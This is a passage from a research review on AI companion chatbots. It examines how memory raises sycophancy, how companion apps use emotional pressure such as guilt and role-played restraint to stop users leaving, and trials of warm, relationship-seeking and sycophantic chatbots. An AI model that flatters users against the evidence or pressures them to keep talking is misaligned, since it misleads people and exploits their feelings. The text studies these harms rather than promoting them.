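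The sample also limits the results. All 38 participants were students, and many of their conversations were about coursework or practical matters, so their histories probably contained less about feelings and relationships than a companion user's would. The two-week histories were also short compared with that of a man Jain and colleagues mention, who became convinced over 300 hours of conversation with ChatGPT that he was a real-life superhero. The researchers expect longer histories to have stronger effects but did not test this. They also did not measure how the extra agreement affected the students, although Kirk and colleagues tested the effect of memory on users in their randomised trial.

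### What stored memories change

Tests with invented users can cover more models and control exactly what a chatbot remembers. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models lists of notes about a user, like those ChatGPT and Claude keep between conversations. Each list came with a question that should have the same answer for everyone. For example, the notes might record that a user thinks renting is always a waste of money, and the question might be how renting compares with buying. A model failed if its answer deferred to the stored belief instead of giving an objective comparison.

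The median failure rate was 97%. GPT-5.2 did best, at 59%, while Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 failed every test. These rates are much higher than a user would normally encounter, because the researchers used an automated search to find combinations of notes and questions that made models fail. They also asked each question three times and counted a failure if any reply was sycophantic, so GPT-5.2's failure rate for a single reply was between about 26% and 59%. Still, failures became much less common when the researchers turned memory off, so the notes caused many of them.

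*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared models with and without several memory systems. GPT-4o-mini's score for resisting false statements related to the user's interests fell from 81 out of 100 without memory to between 38 and 44 with it. Its score for not automatically taking the user's side in moral and social dilemmas fell from 83 to between 43 and 51. The researchers also found that the models gave retrieved memories more than twice as much weight as the user's question, even after adjusting for length.

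Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a stricter definition of failure that counted only unwarranted agreement. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before their message raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by 0.3 to 21.4 percentage points, with an average of 7. Another person's profile made little difference, and a long conversation about science and mathematics slightly reduced agreement. Personal conversations increased it by about 2 points, even when they came from a different user.

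The last of these results fits the leniency in Jain's study, but the result for unrelated text does not, since such text increased agreement in three of Jain's models. The studies also found increases of different sizes for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 45 points in Jain's study but no more than 21 in Meta's. The most likely reasons are that Jain's judge counted any reply without criticism as sycophantic, and that the profiles came with an instruction to personalise. Memory fairly clearly tends to increase sycophancy, but none of these studies shows by how much in ordinary use, and commercial memory systems may work differently from the ones the researchers built.

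Limiting the memories a chatbot receives can reduce sycophancy, but it can also remove useful context. When Pulipaka and colleagues gave the model only the notes that closely matched the question, sycophancy failures fell from 88% to 14%. But failures to use a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97%, which would defeat the purpose of a companion that remembers its user. Instructions telling the model not to treat a user's opinions as facts were a better compromise.

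These effects are weaker in some newer models, though not in Gemini 3 Pro. Memory profiles did not significantly change GPT 5.1's replies in Jain's study, GPT-5.2 had the lowest failure rate in PersistBench, and Claude 4.6 Opus had the smallest increase, 0.3 points, in Meta's study. But GPT 5.1 was still sycophantic without any history, excusing the user in 41% of replies. The newest models in these studies date from early 2026, and companies have released others since. None of the studies tested a companion chatbot such as Replika.

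### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

A chatbot that agrees with people can make them want to keep talking. Companion chatbots may also prolong a conversation by resisting the user's attempt to leave. Many companion apps earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases or advertising, so their makers benefit when users stay longer.

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found that people said goodbye to chatbots in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations across three datasets, and in more than half of some of the longest ones. A farewell gives an app a recognisable moment to try to keep the user talking.

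The team then tested five popular companion apps and Flourish, a wellness app. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot and said goodbye. The researchers collected 200 responses from each app and identified those that used emotional pressure to keep the user from leaving. The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. These five averaged 37.4%, and Flourish had none. The paper's abstract gives 43%, but a later summary of the research, HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), gives "over one-third", which matches the detailed results.

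The most common tactic was suggesting that the user was leaving too soon. Others included claiming to be hurt, demanding an answer and hinting at something the user would miss. Some chatbots role-played physical restraint, such as grabbing the user's arm.

The researchers tested whether these tactics work in a randomised trial with 1,161 adults in May 2025. Participants chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative replies. They could then leave or chat for up to 10 more minutes. The table compares how common each tactic was in the apps with its effect in the trial.

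| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite farewell | – | 0.2 | 16 |
| Hinting at something the user would miss | 15.5% | 3.6 | 98 |
| Physical or coercive restraint | 13.4% | 1.6 | 63 |
| Pressure to answer | 19.8% | 1.5 | 55 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 34.2% | 1.0 | 43 |
| Claiming to be hurt or needy | 21.1% | 0.9 | 42 |

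Another 3.2% of the apps' manipulative replies ignored the goodbye, a tactic the trial did not test. The shares add up to slightly more than 100%, so some replies must have been counted under more than one tactic.

All five tactics kept people chatting longer than the polite farewell. De Freitas and colleagues describe the increase as up to 14-fold, but the figure is that high mainly because people sent almost nothing after a polite farewell. The most effective tactic, the message "Before you go, I want to say one more thing", made people curious about what came next and added about 82 seconds.

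The comparison also overstates how much of the effect was due to emotional pressure, because the polite farewell ended the conversation while the manipulative replies invited an answer. A friendly question such as "Are you doing anything nice this evening?" might also have kept people talking for another message or two, but the trial did not include one.

Many people who replied to a manipulative message were still trying to leave. The researchers read 250 of these conversations, and in 75% of them the person repeated that they were going. Some did so politely, and one offered to come back after eight in the evening. Participants' ratings suggested that curiosity and anger kept them chatting, rather than enjoyment or guilt.

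The audit recorded how the apps replied to goodbyes but does not show whether their makers intended those replies. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers chose popular characters at random, and a character written as a jealous lover might object to a goodbye without any instruction to retain users. Flourish gave no such replies, which suggests that makers can avoid them, but it also differs from the other five apps because it focuses on mental health and sold no premium add-ons at the time of the study.

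These tactics could also make a company lose users. In another experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, manipulative farewells made people more likely to say that they would stop using the app or criticise it to others. Needy and coercive messages provoked the strongest reactions. But long-term users may find a plea not to leave harder to ignore. In the trial that measured guilt, people had talked to the chatbot for only 15 minutes, and the researchers note that guilt usually depends on an established relationship.

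## A month with chatbots that seek a relationship

Kirk and colleagues gave people four weeks to become attached to a chatbot. They randomly assigned each person to one of five levels of relationship-seeking, which is how strongly the chatbot tried to form a bond. All the chatbots used the same underlying model.

### Steering a chatbot's behaviour

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, which pass through a series of layers before the model produces its next word. A steering vector is another list of the same length. Researchers add it to the activations at one layer while the model is running, and this pushes the model towards a particular behaviour:

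steered activations = original activations + λ × v

In this formula, v is the steering vector and λ (lambda) sets the dose. At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual, a positive λ strengthens the behaviour, and a negative λ pushes it the opposite way. Suppose a toy model had only three activations, (0.2, −1.0, 0.5), and v were (0.4, 0.1, −0.2). At λ = 0.5 the steered activations would be (0.4, −0.95, 0.4). The later layers would use these altered numbers, so the reply would change.

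Kirk's team found v using about 16,000 training examples written by AI models. Each example paired a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. The relationship-seeking replies used humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of personal interest, while the relationship-avoiding replies were formal and impersonal. Training adjusted v until adding it made relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made relationship-avoiding replies more likely. It did not change the model itself, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. If a user mentioned an argument with her sister, the chatbot at λ = +1 might say that it knew how much such arguments hurt and had been thinking about her. At λ = −1, it might list steps for resolving family disagreements.

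Written instructions to be warm or cold would have been simpler than steering the model, but users can override them. The researchers simulated users who asked the chatbot to change its manner halfway through, for example to talk like a close friend. Models following written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point. That test used λ = ±1.5, stronger than any setting in the trials, so the milder settings used in the trials may have been easier to override.

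*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) found that the effects of steering vectors vary from one input to the next and are unreliable for many behaviours. Kirk's team therefore checked theirs with 297 people. Their ratings of relationship-seeking rose steadily with λ, and the replies stayed coherent. Across the range of λ used in the trials, the model's scores on most standard tests of knowledge and reasoning also stayed within 2 to 5% of normal.

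Sycophancy was an exception, rising from 36.9% on the researchers' tests at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = +1.5. Ibrahim and colleagues found a similar increase when they trained models for warmth. The warmer chatbots in the trials were therefore probably more sycophantic, and the results cannot separate the effect of seeking a relationship from the effect of agreeing too much.

### One conversation or twenty

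Of the 2,028 UK adults who enrolled in the main trial, 1,996 had at least one of the short weekday conversations, which took place between April and June 2025. Participants were randomly assigned to one of five values of λ (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1), with about 400 people at each. The type of topic and the chatbot's memory were also assigned at random. Half the participants chose from a list of emotional and personal topics, such as health, careers and relationships, while the other half debated UK policy with a chatbot that argued for each proposal. Separately, half had a chatbot that received summaries of their earlier conversations, and the rest had one that started afresh each day.

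Dropout rates did not differ between the groups, which removes a common source of bias in trials of this length. The researchers paid participants £12 an hour, plus bonuses for completing weeks, so people had a reason to return even if they disliked their chatbot.

A separate study assigned 1,506 people to the same conditions but gave them a single session. After a month without further contact, 86.5% returned for a final survey. Comparing it with the month-long study helps show which effects require repeated conversations. However, people were not randomly assigned between the two studies, and those who signed up for a month of daily tasks may have had more free time or more interest in AI than those who signed up for one session.

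The researchers mainly compared the two positive values of λ with the two negative ones. They left the unsteered model out of these comparisons, partly because users could override its manner more easily. The results therefore show how a warm chatbot compares with a deliberately cold one, but are less informative about how it compares with an ordinary one.

### Liking and wanting

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek or continue it. The two usually go together, but a smoker can crave cigarettes he no longer enjoys. Kirk and colleagues measured liking after every conversation by asking how likeable and engaging the chatbot was. Their main measure of wanting was separation distress. Once a week, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this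 week".

After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking chatbots 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Ratings of the relationship-seeking chatbots fell by 0.17 points per session and ratings of the relationship-avoiding ones rose by 0.19, so the rise accounted for slightly more than half of the narrowing.

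This matters for the training methods described earlier because companies often collect users' preferences after a single exchange. A company that did so here would have overestimated how much more engaging people would find the warm chatbots after a month. People still found them slightly more engaging in the last session, so the company would have picked the more engaging kind.

Separation distress, by contrast, rose by an average of 1.9 points a week across all the chatbots, and faster with those that sought a relationship. The table gives the average difference between relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding chatbots for the main ratings, all on 100-point scales.

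| Rating | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| Likeable | +7.4 |
| Engaging | +5.4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 |
| Separation distress | +6.0 |
| Reliance on the chatbot | +2.7 |
| Comfort with sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Seeing the chatbot as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 |
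| Impression that AI seems conscious | +11.0 |
| Belief that AI really is conscious or has feelings | +4.9 |

People found the warm chatbots more pleasant but no more helpful. Most still saw their chatbot as more of a tool than a friend, although the warm ones shifted this view considerably towards "friend". Comfort with sharing personal thoughts averaged 68 points across all conditions, far higher than the other measures of attachment, so people were not very guarded even with a formal chatbot.

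If the trends were linear, the gap in separation distress, calculated from the published coefficients, was roughly 5 points after the first week and 7 after the fourth. Most of the extra distress that the warm chatbots caused would then have been present within five conversations.

Because people may misreport their feelings, the researchers also tested behaviour. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or finish immediately. Pay was fixed, so participants who said goodbye spent extra time without earning more. The 44% who said goodbye reported much more separation distress than those who left (66 points versus 36).

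Some of those goodbyes must have been ordinary politeness, because people also said goodbye after a single session. The odds were about half as high, which works out at roughly 28% of people. The higher rate after a month may reflect familiarity, or differences between the people who joined each study. Goodbyes were most common with moderately warm chatbots but also fairly common with the coldest, so warm chatbots as a group did not get significantly more of them. Among people who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt more negative towards it afterwards, compared with 2.0 to 3.5% for the other versions.

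### Why the warmest chatbot did not have the largest effect

Liking, attachment and interest in future companionship all peaked around λ = 0.5. At λ = 1, people liked the chatbot less and became less attached to it. Kirk and colleagues compare this with the "uncanny valley", the theory that robots become unsettling when they look almost human. A chatbot that claims to have had a childhood or a broken heart may put off users who know these claims are false. The trial did not test this explanation, but its results suggest that more relationship-seeking does not always produce more attachment.

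It also suggests that a product can have close to the maximum effect without looking extreme. The researchers had an AI model score 100 chatbots released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking. Scores rose by nearly one point a year on a ten-point scale, and the median model from 2025 matched the steered chatbot at λ = 0.27. Kirk's team describe this as close to the level with the greatest impact, but 0.27 is almost as close to zero, and the trial tested nothing between 0 and 0.5. The comparison also covers only single replies to 100 prompts, and a companion app may become more relationship-seeking over a long conversation.

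### Mood, health and memory

Participants completed standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social contact before and after the month. The researchers combined the answers into one score for emotional health and one for social health. Relationship-seeking chatbots did not improve or worsen either score. The difference in emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05. For social health it was 0.04, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.10. These ranges rule out all but very small average effects of making a chatbot warm instead of cold, at least over a month of short conversations.

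The warm chatbots improved people's mood in the moment. People who discussed emotional topics rated their mood before and after each conversation, and warm chatbots left them 2.5 points more positive than cold ones. This benefit shrank over the month and, like the relief in De Freitas's one-week study, did not build up into a lasting improvement.

Talking about emotional topics did not help either. After a month, people who had discussed them had very slightly worse emotional health than people who had debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. With a difference that size, a randomly chosen person from the policy group would have better emotional health than one from the emotional group about 52% of the time. The difference could mean that dwelling on problems did a little harm, or that debating policy did a little good.

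Kirk's team used the single-session study to choose between these possibilities. The policy group ended the month in better emotional health than people who had talked to a chatbot once, while the emotional group ended it in about the same health as those people. The researchers suggest that people who had emotional conversations missed out on a benefit they could have had from doing something else. But the policy group may have done better partly because of who signs up for a month-long study. The published figures for the benefit also look odd, since the estimate of 0.09 standard deviations is very close to the bottom of its confidence interval, which runs from 0.08 to 0.25.

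Giving the chatbot a memory of earlier conversations made little difference, although people noticed it. They rated how well the chatbot remembered those conversations at 84 out of 100 with memory and 33 without. Memory did not change how much they liked the chatbot or how healthy they were afterwards, but it moved them about 3 points towards seeing the chatbot as a friend and raised their ratings of how conscious AI seems by 4.5 points.

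One reason for the null results may be that a warm manner already makes users feel remembered. Among people whose chatbot had no memory, those with a relationship-seeking version rated it 13 points more personalised than those with a relationship-avoiding one. A month of short chats on set topics may also have given the chatbot little worth remembering. If someone had talked to a companion about their divorce for a year, it could use its memory in ways that this chatbot could not. The null results also cover only attachment and health, so they do not show whether the extra agreement that memory tends to produce affects a user's judgement.

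### Four profiles and the number needed to harm

Averages can hide opposite reactions, so Kirk and colleagues also estimated each person's trends in liking and wanting, then grouped people by whether each trend went up or down.

| Profile | Liking | Wanting | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned engagement | Up | Up | 45.2% |
| Aligned disengagement | Down | Down | 18.1% |
| Satiation | Up | Down | 13.8% |
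| Dependency | Down | Up | 23.0% |

The researchers describe the last profile as showing "signals of dependency formation". Relationship-seeking chatbots made it more common, with an odds ratio of 1.28. They converted this into a number needed to harm, which epidemiologists use to express how many people must face a risk for one more of them to be affected:

number needed to harm = 1 / (risk with exposure − risk without exposure)

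An odds ratio multiplies odds, not probabilities, so the conversion requires a starting risk. Assume that 21% of people with a relationship-avoiding chatbot fit the dependency profile, a figure consistent with 23% of participants overall. The steps are:

- odds with a relationship-avoiding chatbot: 0.21 / 0.79 = 0.266
- odds with a relationship-seeking chatbot: 0.266 × 1.28 = 0.340
- risk with a relationship-seeking chatbot: 0.340 / 1.340 = 0.254
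- difference in risk: 0.254 − 0.210 = 0.044
- number needed to harm: 1 / 0.044 ≈ 23

For every 23 people who talk to a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, about one more person fits the profile, which is a number needed to harm of 23. The figure was the same for discussing emotional topics instead of politics. Real companion chatbots usually combine a warm manner with personal conversation, so the researchers compared people who had both with people who had neither. The odds ratio was 1.70 and the number needed to harm fell to 11, which would correspond to a rise in risk from about 18% to 27%.

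The figure of 23 is quite uncertain. The researchers used a one-sided test, which checks only for an increase in risk, and got a p-value of 0.025. If the chatbot's manner made no difference, chance would produce an increase at least this large about one time in forty. The more usual two-sided test would roughly double the p-value to 0.05, the conventional threshold. The range calculated back from these numbers runs from almost no effect to one extra case in every 11 people. The evidence for the combined condition is stronger (p = 0.002), although it comes from only about 800 participants.

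About 21 in 100 people would have had the dependency profile even with a cold, formal chatbot, and a relationship-seeking one added four or five more, so relationship-seeking did not cause most cases.

### Whether this was dependency

The classification uses only the direction of each trend, so a person could fit the dependency profile without being dependent. For example, a woman who found her chatbot slightly duller each week and felt slightly sadder on the last Friday would fit it. The paper's supplement tests whether the size of the trends matters, but the headline percentages are based on direction alone.

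This is a serious problem because separation distress rose mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the chatbot. The weekly statement is about feeling sad that the conversations are finished, and in the fourth week they were finished. People may feel the same on the last day of an evening class without having become dependent on it. Over 93% of participants said they had enjoyed the study, and its end also stopped their regular pay.

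The study's routine and pay were the same for everyone, so enjoyment of the study and the loss of pay don't easily explain why distress was higher with warm chatbots. The random assignment provides good evidence that a relationship-seeking manner made people sadder to stop, but much weaker evidence that they came to want the chatbot more over the month, as happens with a craving.

Participants also had little chance to show wanting through their behaviour. The study told them when to talk and for how long, and their main conversations totalled about one and a half to three and a half hours over the month. They could not stay up late talking to the chatbot, or try to cut down and fail. The researchers did ask whether participants wished they could talk to it between sessions, but people may report a wish that they would not act on.

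A difference in timing also weakens the comparison with a single session. Relationship-seeking chatbots increased interest in future AI companionship by 5.8 points after a month of conversations, but by a non-significant 1.3 points in the single-session study. This suggests that the effect requires repeated conversations. However, the month-long group answered on the day of their last conversation, while the single-session group answered a month after theirs, so the effect of a single session might have faded. The same problem applies to beliefs about whether AI is conscious, which also changed only in the longer study.

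Kirk and colleagues do not claim to have found addiction. They point out that excitement also fades while attachment deepens in long human relationships, and that this can be healthy. They are concerned because people felt less understood by the chatbot as the month went on and were no healthier at the end. They see severe dependency as involving continued use despite harm, and think their results fit better with heavy use taking time from more worthwhile activities. The trial could not observe this directly because it took up so little of the day.

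### Attachment and addiction as labels

Researchers disagree about whether to call such bonds attachment, dependence or addiction. In attachment theory, which began with infants and their carers, people relate to an attachment figure in four ways. They try to stay close to the figure, turn to it for comfort when distressed (a "safe haven"), feel distressed when separated from it, and draw on it for the security to explore the world (a "secure base").

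De Freitas argues that people's use of AI companions shows all four. For closeness, he cites interviews with 14 Replika users, who talked to the app daily and sometimes kept it open while they worked. In another study, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a close family member, while ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below every human relationship. For the secure base, he cites a six-week study in which students who used a wellness chatbot came to feel more connected to their university. He acknowledges that the secure base is the weakest part of his case.

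Impram, Szabo and colleagues reached a more sceptical conclusion in a review for *Addictive Behaviors Reports*. According to Dolan's *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (2026), they examined 12 studies of robots and chatbots from 2010 to 2025. People formed bonds that mattered to them, but the studies did not establish that these bonds were attachment in the full sense or a distinct behavioural addiction. The reviewers also criticised researchers for treating physical robots, scripted chatbots and modern language models as if they were alike.

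The two positions are closer than they sound. De Freitas gathers evidence for each of the four functions from different studies of different people. If attachment requires one bond to serve all four for the same person, that evidence is suggestive but incomplete. Kirk's trial does not fill the gap, because although it measured distress at separation and included questions about reliance that relate to closeness and comfort, it did not measure whether the chatbot gave people the confidence to do other things.

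Dolan reports that the records of the review's original database search had not survived, so the reviewers had to recheck the included studies, removing two and adding one they had overlooked. They do not present the 12 studies as a complete set. A review of so few studies can show that attachment is unproven, but it is weak evidence that attachment does not occur.

Scales of AI attachment may not settle the matter, because they can measure something other than what attachment theory describes. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* (2026), an editorial, describes a 15-item scale that its developers tested on 1,259 people. The scale's three parts cover emotional closeness, the use of AI in place of human contact, and moral consideration for the AI. Someone could score highly on all three without using a chatbot as a secure base. The editorial proposes a narrower concept, "AI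 attachment dysregulation", for people who cannot adapt when their relationship with a particular AI changes. It presents this as an idea to test, not an established syndrome, and leaves open whether it would predict anything that existing measures of dependence do not.

Showing addiction requires different evidence, such as a loss of control or continued use despite harm. Dolan notes that relying on a chatbot for reassurance is not enough by itself. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* (2026) similarly uses "dependence" only for impaired control or harm to daily functioning. Kirk's dependency profile records neither, so its name is misleading by that standard.

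Other researchers use the terms "attachment" and "addiction" more loosely. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (2026), a review of research on problematic AI use, describes one study that defines addiction to generative AI as excessive attachment and difficulty in stopping. Because this definition makes attachment part of addiction, it cannot help show whether one leads to the other.

Some researchers think addiction is the right word. In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) identified three patterns in users' own accounts: escapist role-play, artificial companionship, and endless pursuit of information. UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) reports that these habits were affecting some people's daily lives, and that the researchers partly blame chatbots' ability to grant almost any request instantly.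 Users' accounts can describe the loss of control that Kirk's trial could not observe, but they cannot show how common it is or whether the chatbot caused it. Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, also favour treating intensive chatbot use as a possible behavioural addiction, especially in people vulnerable to psychosis, but their article is a viewpoint that draws on early clinical observations.

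Whether the bond is called an addiction or an attachment affects what people would do about it. If a widower turns to an AI companion each evening for comfort and otherwise lives as he wants to, calling him an addict suggests that he should stop, and he might then lose something he values. If he has tried to cut down, failed, and stopped seeing his children, calling the bond an attachment could make a serious problem sound benign. Researchers cannot distinguish these two cases from a rating of sadness on a Friday afternoon.

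## Three weeks of advice from a sycophantic chatbot

The chatbots that sought a relationship in Kirk's trial were also more sycophantic, so it could not show which quality affected people. Other researchers have varied sycophancy separately from warmth, first in single conversations and then over three weeks.

### One conversation about a quarrel

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being in one of four disputes taken from the Reddit forum that Jain's team had also used. Forum users had decided against the poster each time, but GPT-4o had taken the poster's side. Participants read either a sycophantic reply or one that agreed with the forum users. In the other experiment, 800 people recalled a conflict of their own and discussed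 it with a chatbot for eight turns.

Everyone then rated how much they thought they had been in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising or changing their behaviour. The table shows the difference a sycophantic reply made, in points on seven-point scales.

| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair | Willingness to ask the adviser again |
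|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.83 |
| Imagined dispute, adviser described as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.96 |
| Real conflict, live conversation | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.61 |

The effects were smaller for real conflicts, perhaps because people had already made up their minds about a quarrel they had lived through. People were still about 10% less willing to make amends after one conversation, a drop of 0.49 points. In their messages to the other person, 75% of participants who had received a non-sycophantic reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received a sycophantic one.

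Telling participants that a human had written the reply made them trust the writer more but did not change these effects on judgement. A warm tone did not change them either, which suggests that the content of a sycophantic reply matters more than its friendliness, at least for how people judge a dispute.

The experiments compared replies that approved of the user's conduct with replies that disapproved of it, and had no neutral chatbot, so some of the difference may have come from criticism making people more contrite. Cheng and colleagues had considered a neutral reply but found that readers often took it as approval. The comparison can help a company decide whether its chatbot should flatter users or criticise them, but it cannot show whether flattery leaves people less willing to apologise than they were before they asked for advice.

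The "dependence" in the paper's title refers to trust in the adviser and willingness to ask it again. Both rose, but people can plan to use a chatbot again without finding it hard to control their use. Myra Cheng, the lead author, told Stanford (2026) that she worries people will lose the skills to deal with difficult social situations. Such a loss would take many conversations to appear.

### What people want from friends and get from a chatbot

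Two of the same researchers, Cheng and Cinoo Lee, also worked on a longer project, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026). The team ran five studies with 3,075 American adults and registered its hypotheses and analyses in advance.

They first asked 228 people to describe a personal situation and rate the kinds of support they would want from either someone close to them or an AI. Another 391 people then discussed a situation of their own with a sycophantic or neutral chatbot and rated the support they received. The table gives both sets of results as standardised effects.

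| Kind of support | Wanted more from a close person than from AI (d) | Received more from the sycophantic chatbot than the neutral one (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional: understanding and care | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Esteem: validation and recognition of strengths | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Certainty about what to do next | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Information and practical advice | −0.04 (not significant) | 0.07 (not significant) |

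People mainly wanted care and validation from friends and family, and the sycophantic chatbot provided more of both than the neutral one did. It was no better at giving practical advice.

In the third study, 592 people named someone they would normally turn to, talked to one of the two chatbots, and then predicted how a conversation with that person would go. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to make the person understand them (d = 0.18). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26). This feeling could be harmless, since someone who has settled a worry has no need to raise it again, but it could also mean that a friend never gets the chance to disagree.

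### How the three-week trial worked

The fourth study tested whether such effects last. The researchers recruited 1,400 adults, matched as a group to the US census on age, gender and ethnicity, and randomly assigned each to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or no chatbot. The results cover 1,364 of them.

All three chatbots ran on the same version of GPT-4o, with the same instructions on tone and formatting. The researchers built each one differently:

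- The sycophantic chatbot had an instruction to agree with users and support their views.
- The neutral chatbot wrote a reply without any instruction about taking sides. Because GPT-4o tends to side with the user anyway, a language model then edited the reply to remove any validating language.
- The challenging chatbot had the neutral chatbot's instructions and a hidden, pre-written exchange in which a user asked it to point out contradictions and flaws in reasoning.

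Participants with a chatbot had four conversations a week for three weeks, and each conversation lasted 7 to 20 turns. They chose from 16 topics, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep. About 84% completed all 12 conversations, and dropout rates did not differ significantly between the three chatbots. The group without a chatbot only filled in the surveys at the beginning and end.

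The following table compares the sycophantic chatbot with the neutral one. Intellectual humility means recognising that one's own views may be wrong.

| Outcome | Result with the sycophantic chatbot | Size of d | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for advice from close people over AI | 0.37 points smaller | 0.19 | 0.034 |
| Satisfaction with real social interactions | 5.51 against 5.70 out of 7 | 0.20 | 0.022 |
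| Time spent with other people | No significant difference | 0.03 | 0.72 |
| Feeling understood by other people | No significant difference | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| Intellectual humility | No significant difference | 0.01 | 0.86 |
| Rating oneself above the average person | No significant difference | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| Rating oneself above people one knows | No significant difference | 0.11 | 0.08 |

The two significant effects are small. A 0.19-point fall in satisfaction is equivalent to about one person in five choosing an answer one step lower on the scale. People in both groups were still fairly satisfied with their social lives and spent about as much time with others, so three weeks of flattery caused no measurable social displacement.

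According to the paper's abstract, participants became nearly as likely to seek advice from the sycophantic chatbot as from close friends and family. Sycophancy can explain only part of this, because the neutral group's preference for friends and family was only 0.37 points stronger on a seven-point scale. People who had spent three weeks discussing their problems with the neutral chatbot were therefore also fairly willing to consult it again.

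The difference in advice-seeking between the groups appeared early and lasted all three weeks, with little sign that it was still growing. It is hard to say how much anyone's preference changed over the trial, because the survey beforehand asked about AI chatbots in general and the weekly ones asked about the participant's own chatbot. The comparison between groups is still fair because participants were randomly assigned, and the result held when the researchers adjusted for answers to the first survey.

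People did feel slightly more understood by their chatbot as the weeks passed, and this rating rose faster with the sycophantic one. In Kirk's trial, people felt less understood as the month went on. Kirk's participants had shorter conversations, and half of them debated policy, whereas everyone in this trial discussed personal decisions. Neither trial shows whether these differences explain the opposite trends.

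### Why other people might become less satisfying

Ibrahim and colleagues think that an easy source of understanding raises the standard by which people judge their friends and family. Participants felt more understood by the people in their lives than by the AI, by 0.56 points with the neutral chatbot and 0.13 points with the sycophantic one. In a mediation analysis, the narrower gap accounted for 41% of the difference in social satisfaction. How understood people felt by the AI did not account for the difference on its own.

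This pattern is weaker support for the theory than it seems, because the gap combines two ratings. The sycophantic chatbot changed people's ratings of how understood they felt by the AI. Their ratings of how understood they felt by friends and family probably correlate with social satisfaction whether or not they use a chatbot. Subtracting one rating from the other can therefore link the chatbot to lower satisfaction even if nobody is comparing their friends with it. The gap also explains less than half of the difference.

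A simpler possibility is that people acted on bad advice. The sycophantic chatbot's advice was more self-focused and less considerate of others than the other chatbots' advice, and participants reported stronger intentions to follow it. If the chatbot persuaded a man that he was right not to help his brother move house, that alone may have made the next family dinner less pleasant.

The researchers tested another explanation, that the chatbot had turned people against those they were arguing with. In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with the neutral chatbot. This result also suggests that some of the effect in Cheng's experiments came from the disapproving replies. But Cheng's team asked about being in the right and making amends, which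 are not quite the same as blame and perspective-taking. An experiment with one conversation also cannot rule out a change over twelve conversations.

### How much weight the trial can bear

The finding on social satisfaction needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. The researchers preregistered the measure, but only as exploratory. Their four main outcomes were the preference for advice from AI over people, feeling understood by people, intellectual humility and self-enhancement (rating oneself above others). Only the preference for AI advice differed significantly from that in the neutral group. A study that examines many secondary outcomes will sometimes find a difference by chance. The researchers adjusted the p-value of 0.022 for comparisons within each hypothesis, but this does not fully account for the number of outcomes they measured.

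The topics probably made the effects larger than they would be in ordinary use. The researchers chose situations in which the user was considering something unwise or had already done it, so that validation could do real harm. This is a sensible way to test whether sycophancy can be harmful, but it is less informative about someone who mostly tells a companion about a good film or a tiring day, when agreement carries little risk.

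The neutral chatbot was also unlike most products, because a second pass had removed the validating language that GPT-4o normally produces. This may have removed some warranted reassurance along with the flattery. The trial measured the difference between an openly agreeable chatbot and one that avoids taking sides. The difference between ordinary ChatGPT and a less sycophantic version could be smaller.

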